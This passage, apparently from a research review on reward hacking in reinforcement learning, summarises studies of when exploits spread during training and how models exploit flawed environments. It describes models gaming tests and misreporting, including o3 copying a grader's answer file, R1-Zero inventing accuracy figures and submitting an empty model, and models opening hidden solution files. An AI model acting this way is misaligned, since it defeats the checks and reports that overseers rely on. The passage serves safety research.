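In a second set of runs, the rewarded word was "silver" and the model also earned reward for following writing rules. The word spread fastest, in 38 steps, when the model had to satisfy every rule at once and almost never could. It took 77 steps when the model could steadily improve at following the rules, and about 50 when the rules were so easy that the model always earned full marks. Easy problems protected Lyu and colleagues' model from learning its exploit, because a wrong answer that fools a judge earns the same reward as a right one and so has no advantage where right answers are common. "Silver" earned extra reward on top of the marks for following the rules, so a response containing it still had an advantage when all the others had full marks.

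In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) compared recipes on a much larger scale, with 325 runs of 33 recipes. They trained models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems that had one of two flaws. In most runs, the model could tamper by supplying its own version of the function that tested its code. In the rest, a solution could earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the problem. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts were exploits.

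Models that exploited more often at the start did not reliably reach onset earlier, and some took longer. Even with the same starting model, the timing changed with the number of rollouts per problem, the learning rate and the order of the problems. It also differed between repeated runs of the same recipe.

This conflicts with Lyu and colleagues' result less than it seems to. Exploits competing in the same run share the same problems, learning rate and number of rollouts, so those factors can't explain which comes first, and exposure explains most of the remaining difference. Those factors do differ between recipes, so the initial rate of exploitation is only one of several influences there. Lyu and colleagues' own runs also show that exposure isn't the only influence, since exploits with high exposure spread on hard problems but not on easy ones.

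Deng and colleagues raised the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to as many as 64 while keeping the number of problems per step the same. With 64 rollouts, the model samples four times as many exploits in each step. Exploitation took over sooner, as greater exposure to exploits would predict.

The order of the problems affects how much each exploit gains. When training started with easy problems, a common practice, the model began exploiting earlier than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where correct solutions are too rare to compete with exploits. They built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve, exploit or fail each problem. The simulator samples rollouts from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities for those problems and for others, because learning to cheat on one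 problem can encourage cheating elsewhere.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict when exploitation would begin under eight recipes for the larger one. The predictions were typically off by about 11 percent. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were off by about 24 percent, because the timing varies so much from run to run. They also used the simulator to choose four new problem orders. In real training with these orders, exploitation took over almost twice as late on average as with four ordinary orders, and the model solved slightly more problems without the exploit before then.

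Initial exposure did not predict which behavior would dominate in the runs where passing the visible examples was enough. At first, most of the solutions that passed only those examples were ordinary mistakes. Deliberate hard-coding of the expected outputs was much rarer, yet it came to dominate. Hard-coding is a single strategy that works on almost any problem with visible examples, whereas a flawed method that happens to pass one set of examples may fail the next. As with "Thought process:", a rarer exploit that succeeds more reliably can eventually become dominant if the model keeps sampling it.

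## What trained language models never reach, and exploits they show without training on them

Nobody can list every exploit a large model might use, so it is hard to measure how many training never samples. Correct answers to hard questions are much easier to count. If a model never samples the correct answer to a question, the reward for that answer cannot affect an update, just like the reward for a button the robot never presses. Comparing the questions a model can answer before and after training therefore gives a rough idea of how often reinforcement learning produces behaviour the model could not reach before.

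### Questions gained and lost

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues define a model's empirical support as the set of questions for which at least one of n sampled answers passes a check. Sampling can miss rare correct answers, just as it can miss rare tampering. With 8,192 samples, a question the model gets right once in a thousand tries is almost certain to be in the set, while one it gets right once in 100,000 tries has about an 8 percent chance.

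Wu and colleagues compared six trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with the models they were trained from. They sampled 4,096 or 8,192 answers to each mathematics question and 1,024 to 16,384 to each question in other subjects, such as logic and programming.

| Trained model | Questions the starting model never solved | Of these, solved after training | Questions the starting model solved | Of these, not solved after training |
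|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 841 | 36 (4.3%) | 2,563 | 163 (6.4%) |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 841 | 48 (5.7%) | 2,563 | 175 (6.8%) |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 633 | 28 (4.4%) | 2,771 | 56 (2.0%) |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 633 | 26 (4.1%) | 2,771 | 86 (3.1%) |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 509 | 8 (1.6%) | 2,441 | 23 (0.9%) |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 453 | 16 (3.5%) | 2,497 | 23 (0.9%) |

Newly solved questions made up at most 2 percent of everything a trained model could solve. Every model lost more questions than it gained, partly because the starting models could already solve most of them. The third column, which matters more for exploits, shows that after training the models could solve between 1.6 and 5.7 percent of the questions that the starting models had failed in thousands of tries.

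Some of these gains and losses are chance. If a model has a 1 in 8,192 chance of answering a question correctly on each try, and it gets two separate rounds of 8,192 tries, there is a 47 percent chance that it will solve the question in one round but not the other, even if the model has not changed. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain why there were 175 losses and only 48 gains, but it may explain some of the 48 gains.

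In many cases, the check also covers only the final answer. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would almost certainly find the right one in 8,192 tries. With that many tries per question on the 2024 competition, the starting model solved 28 of the 30 questions and ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved 25. Some of the starting model's successes may have been lucky guesses that training made rarer.

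Training mostly made the model far more likely to find solutions it could already reach. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, the starting model was right 12 percent of the time with one try, and the trained model, ProRL, was right 96 percent of the time. With 2,048 tries, both solved every puzzle. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, training raised success with one try from 4 to 28 percent, but with 1,024 tries the starting model solved 40 percent and ProRL only 30 percent.

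ProRL kept its lead at the largest budget on three kinds of puzzle: colouring graphs with 20 vertices, one-dimensional pattern puzzles, and a planning task called boxnet. Its second version gained 48 questions, 39 of them outside mathematics. These results fit some researchers' view that reinforcement learning adds more where the starting model has had little training. A flaw in a newly built training environment may be more like an unfamiliar puzzle than a mathematics question, so the mathematics results alone could understate how often training reaches a new exploit.

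Wu and colleagues also measured how training changed the probability of solutions that the models did not sample. For AIME 2024 questions that neither ProRL nor its starting model could solve, they used reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4. Training made the average token in this reasoning about 40 percent less probable. On olympiad questions that only the trained model solved, Claude's reasoning became more probable. These results fit the softmax calculation, in which unsampled behaviours usually lose probability as sampled ones gain it.

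Imitation does not have this limit, because the model learns from solutions it did not have to sample itself. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. On Minerva, a set of 272 science and mathematics questions, fine-tuning gained 28 questions and lost 18, while reinforcement learning gained 12 and lost 34. The copy trained by reinforcement learning still scored higher with a single try, at 41 percent against 36.

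### Answers that disappear during training

The losses tend to grow as training continues. In another run that Wu and colleagues followed, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had gained 13 olympiad questions and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300, it had gained only 5 and lost 61.

Reinforcement learning helps least on questions the starting model rarely solves. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) grouped questions by how many of 256 answers the starting model got right. On training questions with 65 to 128 correct answers, training raised the success rate by about 37 percentage points. On questions where the starting model almost never succeeded, the improvement was negligible, and many questions with a small chance of success ended with no correct answers. If a batch contains one hard question and several easier ones, the easier ones supply nearly all the rewarded answers, and the changes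 that favour those answers can make a correct answer to the hard question even rarer.

Drawing more samples does not always recover the answers a model loses during training. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) followed 150 problems through training, with 320 samples for each. The model solved 91 of them at step 50, but at step 275 it solved only 58 of those and no new ones. It then solved none of the 33 lost problems in up to 2,048 samples each, although it solved each of 33 similar problems that it had not lost within 64 samples. Formatting errors in the answers may account for some of these losses.

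*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) found that trained models fell behind their starting models, when both had many tries, because of a small group of "locked" prompts. The trained models nearly always finished their answers properly, but 51 to 88 percent of their answers to a locked prompt were the same wrong answer. One model had 22 locked prompts, and 13 of them produced no success in 4,352 samples each. By the 3/N rule, the chance of success on each of those 13 is probably below one in 1,450.

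An exploit can disappear in the same way if the model rarely samples it and honest work keeps earning reward. But exploits differ from correct answers in that most correct answers help on only one question, while a trick that fools a judge may work on every question. In a training step with 32 questions and eight rollouts each, a trick with a one-in-a-thousand chance per rollout has a 23 percent chance of appearing at least once. A correct answer to one particular question, with the same chance per rollout, has only a 0.8 percent chance of appearing in that question's eight rollouts. Training is therefore more likely to find and strengthen a general exploit than these counts of lost and gained answers suggest.

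### Eight failures are weak evidence

GRPO gets no reward signal from a question when all eight attempts fail, but the model may still be able to solve it occasionally. If the model has a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt, it will fail all eight 92 percent of the time. With 256 attempts, it would have a 92 percent chance of solving the question at least once.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 20 passes through the data and tested it after each pass, allowing 256 tries per question. The model learned to solve some questions that it had failed in all 256 tries before training, mostly early in training. But it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before, so the total fell. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the share solved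 within 256 tries fell from 78.5 percent to 68.7 percent under REINFORCE.

A first success after many failures may be luck, or training on other questions may have made the model better at this one. A model with a fixed 2 percent chance of solving a question on each try has an 85 percent chance of failing all of its first eight tries and an 80 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 80. To show that training helped, researchers have to give the model the same number of tries before and after training.

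In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model repeatedly on the same 1,024 questions, then restarted training twice from one saved version with different random draws. With 64 tries per question, an average of 120 training questions went from unsolved to solved in one continuation, and 116 went from solved to unsolved. In the other, the numbers were 118 and 103. Most of these changes seem to come from questions near the edge of the model's ability, which it solves in some sets of 64 tries but not in others.

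The continuations were also tested on questions outside the training set, so training could not have rewarded the model for answering them correctly. On Math-Beyond, a difficult set, the two continuations solved about 12 and 8 of 134 previously unsolved questions, and each lost about 5 that had been solved before. Any real improvement must have come from training on other questions, but the numbers are too small to measure it well.

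*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) gives stronger evidence of improvement. It tracked 147 problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 64 tries. Before training, with the least guidance from a stronger model, the model solved 2.2 percent of them in eight tries. After 300 to 400 steps of GRPO, it solved about 24 percent in eight tries. Luck can't explain that rise because the number of tries stayed the same. Training on other problems probably produced the first successes, and rewards for those successes could then have increased the gain.

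The gain stopped there, and at step 1,200 the trained model still failed all eight tries on more than three quarters of the 147 problems. Yet with the most guidance, the untrained model solved 85 percent of them within eight tries. It could complete most of the solutions when given enough of the beginning, but it almost never sampled that beginning by itself. For the same reason, a model could fail to find a long exploit until a prompt or a file supplies its first steps.

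In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) tested more directly whether reward can help before the first success. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems and used five methods to supply the physical set-up for problems it almost never solved. Reward raised the success rate on a problem only once the model had sampled a success on that problem. Supplying the set-up changed the model's behaviour during training, but Yang found no clear benefit over ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems.

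The same paper compares 20 released models with their starting models and separates out answers cut off by the token limit. At limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, most of the change in scores, up or down, came from how often models finished within the limit. On problems chosen because the trained model did better at the 4,000-token limit, the trained model scored 68 percent at that limit and the starting model scored 44 percent. With 64,000 tokens, the starting model scored 80 percent. A short limit can therefore make a solution look unreachable when the model only needs more tokens to finish it.

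Yang counted a problem as newly reached if the starting model finished all eight tries and got every one wrong. After subtracting the reverse cases, such problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to any score. Even that may be an overestimate, because when Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5 percent (about five) held up after more sampling or a reading of the solutions.

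The evidence for training is more favourable in image generation. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) gave a text-to-image model and its trained version up to 128 tries at each of 398 prompts. The trained model solved 20 prompts that the starting model did not, and the starting model solved 3 that the trained model did not, or 5 after the human judges agreed on written rules for disputed cases. With 1,024 tries, the starting model solved 10 of the 20. Most of the other 10 specified both a particular position and unusual colours for objects, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. Training can enable a model to produce an unsampled combination if it has learned the parts separately.

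### Learning only from failures

Some newer methods do use groups in which every attempt fails. Chen and colleagues trained versions of their model, each only on questions with a particular number of successes in eight tries. One version used only questions with no successes, so every rollout in an update received a reward of −1. Once a question produced a correct answer, the algorithm left that question out of the update. It therefore never rewarded a correct answer, but on both difficult benchmarks the model could solve more questions within 256 tries than before training.

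Penalising the common wrong answers had moved probability to answers the model rarely gave, some of which were correct. The same shift makes tampering slightly more likely when the person forgets to reward honest work. It helps the model find neglected solutions, but the update does not distinguish them from neglected exploits.

Zhu and colleagues tried to direct the penalties more precisely. They found that failed attempts at questions the model later solved tended to show more uncertainty in the first fifth of the text than failed attempts at questions that stayed unsolved, which became predictable sooner. Their method therefore gives larger penalties to failures with more early uncertainty, where an update can more easily redirect the model. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, it raised the share of questions solved within 256 tries by 10.0 and 6.6 percentage points, which is only about three and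 two of the 30 questions in each competition.

An agent that could read its own training code could not infer much from a string of zero rewards alone. Ordinary GRPO leaves the model unchanged after these zeros, while these newer methods push it towards things it has not tried. Developers who adopt the newer methods to solve harder problems therefore also lose some of the protection against exploits that the model rarely samples.

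### Exploits in unfamiliar grid worlds

A model can also show an exploit in a task it has never trained on. In Çağatan and Zhao's tests, GPT-5-mini earned far more visible reward than hidden score on a tomato-watering task. Their prompts gave the model a text picture of the grid, its position and the possible actions, but no description of the goal or the reward rules.

In one task, a boat race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designer wants it to complete laps. After step 36 of one episode, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two cells to collect the reward from a single arrow. It noted in its written reasoning that it had been oscillating, but it continued. GPT-5-mini's average hidden score was 12.7, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48.4.

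In another task, the shortest route crosses a square that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. All four large models preferred that route whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 in visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score.

These models had to guess what the designer wanted, so some failures could be misunderstandings. Çağatan and Zhao checked this by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half the Thinking version's score without that instruction. Misunderstanding can also make a model look safe. On a task that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, the Thinking version scored well because it mistook the switch-off square for an object to collect and walked into it.

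The small Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, scored badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score before any training on these tasks. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward created a gap between the two. In the boat race, the versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to go back and forth over one arrow, ending with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0.

Completing laps would have earned about 50 in visible reward, more than twice as much as the exploit. But the models never sampled this behavior, so its reward could not shape their policy, just as the reward for pressing a button cannot shape the policy of an agent that never presses it.

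On the supervisor task, the smallest models never found the safe route either. Çağatan and Zhao tried a method that credits each step separately, but the results were the same because the model had not explored the safe route, which left the method nothing to credit. The largest model was a partial exception. During training, its hidden score rose to about 25 and its visible reward rose to about 40, but it still used the shortcut.

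The small models learned the exploit from the reward it earned them, but the large commercial models used it without any training on these grids. Çağatan and Zhao note that developers often train such models with reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, and that outsiders cannot separate the effects of that training from other causes. The large models may have learned in other tasks to go for the nearest reward, or they may read a grid well enough to find the reward.

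### Finding an exploit within a conversation

A language model can find an exploit and repeat it without any change to its weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a simulated file system to a collection of text games and planted four kinds of exploit in it: a hidden file with the solution, a bug in the game's code, a file showing the opponent's instructions, and a file that could change what the opponent reads. Because they planted the exploits themselves, a program could record every use.

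In one experiment, five models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier games. Three of them used the hidden solution, which was stored in a file, at some point. They often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first opened the file. After that, they almost always opened it again.

The repeated use of the file resembles what happens when a training run first samples an exploit, except that in training, reward changes the weights. Here, the record of earlier games stayed in the model's context, the text it can read while it works, so the model could read where the file was. Models may also have been more willing to cheat from the start in the conversations where they used the file, in which case the repeat rate overstates the effect of the first discovery.

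The other two models did not use the file in 20 series of ten games each. Both used exploits in other games, so a clean result in one setting is little evidence about the next. A larger test covered 12 models and 21 games, with three games per series. Models used the bug in 34.8 percent of the series where it was available, but changed an opponent's instructions in only 3.8 percent. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution in this test but exploited the bug in 28 percent of the series where it could.

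Harder games generally led to more exploits. Telling the models not to exploit the environment reduced the rate, but not to zero. Telling them that their existence depended on winning made little difference, and two models exploited slightly less.

Most of these acts are specification gaming. For example, a model that reads the answer to a word puzzle does not change how the puzzle is scored. The program also counts any reading of a hidden file as an exploit, even if the model opened the file while looking around. The results are better evidence of what models do when a shortcut is available than of a wish to interfere with reward.

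### Related models with different training

An ideal test of whether reinforcement learning makes exploits more common in new tasks would compare two models that differ only in that training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) came close by comparing DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then developed V3 mainly with supervised fine-tuning and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning.

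Thaman gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. V3 used an exploit in 0.6 percent of its runs (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6 percent) and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5 percent). The intervals don't overlap, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, which appeared in all four families of tasks.

The comparison can't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the difference, because everything after the models' initial training differed. V3's fine-tuning may have discouraged exploits that R1-Zero's training did not. Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern, with exploit rates of 0.9 percent for GPT-4o and 11.8 percent for o3. o3 had much more reinforcement learning, but it and GPT-4o differ in even more ways than V3 and R1-Zero do.

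In one of o3's exploits, the task was to find the entries in a file of service logs that met certain conditions. Doing this without cheating takes about eight commands. In two commands, the model listed the files in its workspace, noticed one that belonged to the grader and already held the answers, and copied the answers.

R1-Zero found another shortcut in a task that involved training a statistical model. It read the program that checked submissions and saw that the program never loaded the finished model. It then invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file. Other runs included tampering, such as editing the code that measured the result.

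Thaman then made the tasks harder to solve legitimately without changing the available exploits. R1-Zero's exploit rate rose from 13.9 to 22.3 percent, and V3's rose from 0.6 to 3.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had used no exploits in the standard tasks but used them in 1.8 and 1.2 percent of the harder ones. Those last two increases are too small to be statistically reliable on their own, but the rate rose for all 13 models.

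These two models showed no exploits in the standard tasks, but they could still exploit such tasks rarely. Thaman gives an upper limit of 1.3 percent for each model, which would allow up to 130 exploits in 10,000 similar tasks. Restricting access to files and protecting the grader reduced the average exploit rate across all models from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, with almost no effect on how many tasks they completed.

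These results show what the models did, but not whether they had sampled similar acts during training and been rewarded for them. Only someone with the training records could check.

### Why an exploit may need no reward of its own

The safety claim is that an agent that never tampered in training will not tamper later. How o3 copied the file suggests a way this claim can fail, even if o3 never sampled anything like that copying in training.

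Suppose a task contains an answer file, and using it takes three habits: listing everything in the workspace, opening files that the task does not mention, and using a ready-made result instead of working it out. If a model starts with a 10 percent chance of doing each, independently of the others, it starts with a 0.1 percent chance of using the file.

Now suppose the developer trains the model on tasks without answer files. Listing the workspace helps it find its inputs, opening unmentioned files helps it understand a project, and reusing existing results saves time. Because these habits earn reward in honest work, training raises the probability of each to 50 percent. The model never samples the exploit during this training, so the exploit's reward never enters an update. Yet the first time the model is given a task with an answer file, it has a 12.5 percent chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of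 using it.

The training-run claim holds throughout this example, but the safety claim fails. A skilled model can be likely to carry out a long exploit because each step is familiar. The earlier figure of 1 in 1.7 billion for a five-step route was for a robot that chose every step at random.

Training may also have rewarded similar exploits. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, models that had learned to cheat on number puzzles went on to cheat on programming problems. Cheating can spread this way because a neural network uses the same weights for different tasks. A model that can plan may not even need to have learned a similar exploit, if it can work out from the files it can read that editing the grader would raise its score.

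These routes matter less for exploits that need an unfamiliar idea or a long sequence with no useful steps along the way. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the starting models failed hundreds of questions in thousands of tries, and they still couldn't solve most of them after training. Overwriting a value deep inside a well-isolated training system may be that kind of exploit for some models, but reading a file, editing a test or adjusting a timer is ordinary work for a coding agent.

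A developer who searches the training records and finds no tampering can rule out one possible cause of later tampering, which is that training rewarded it. To learn whether the model will tamper, the developer still has to test it in situations where tampering is possible and honest work is hard.
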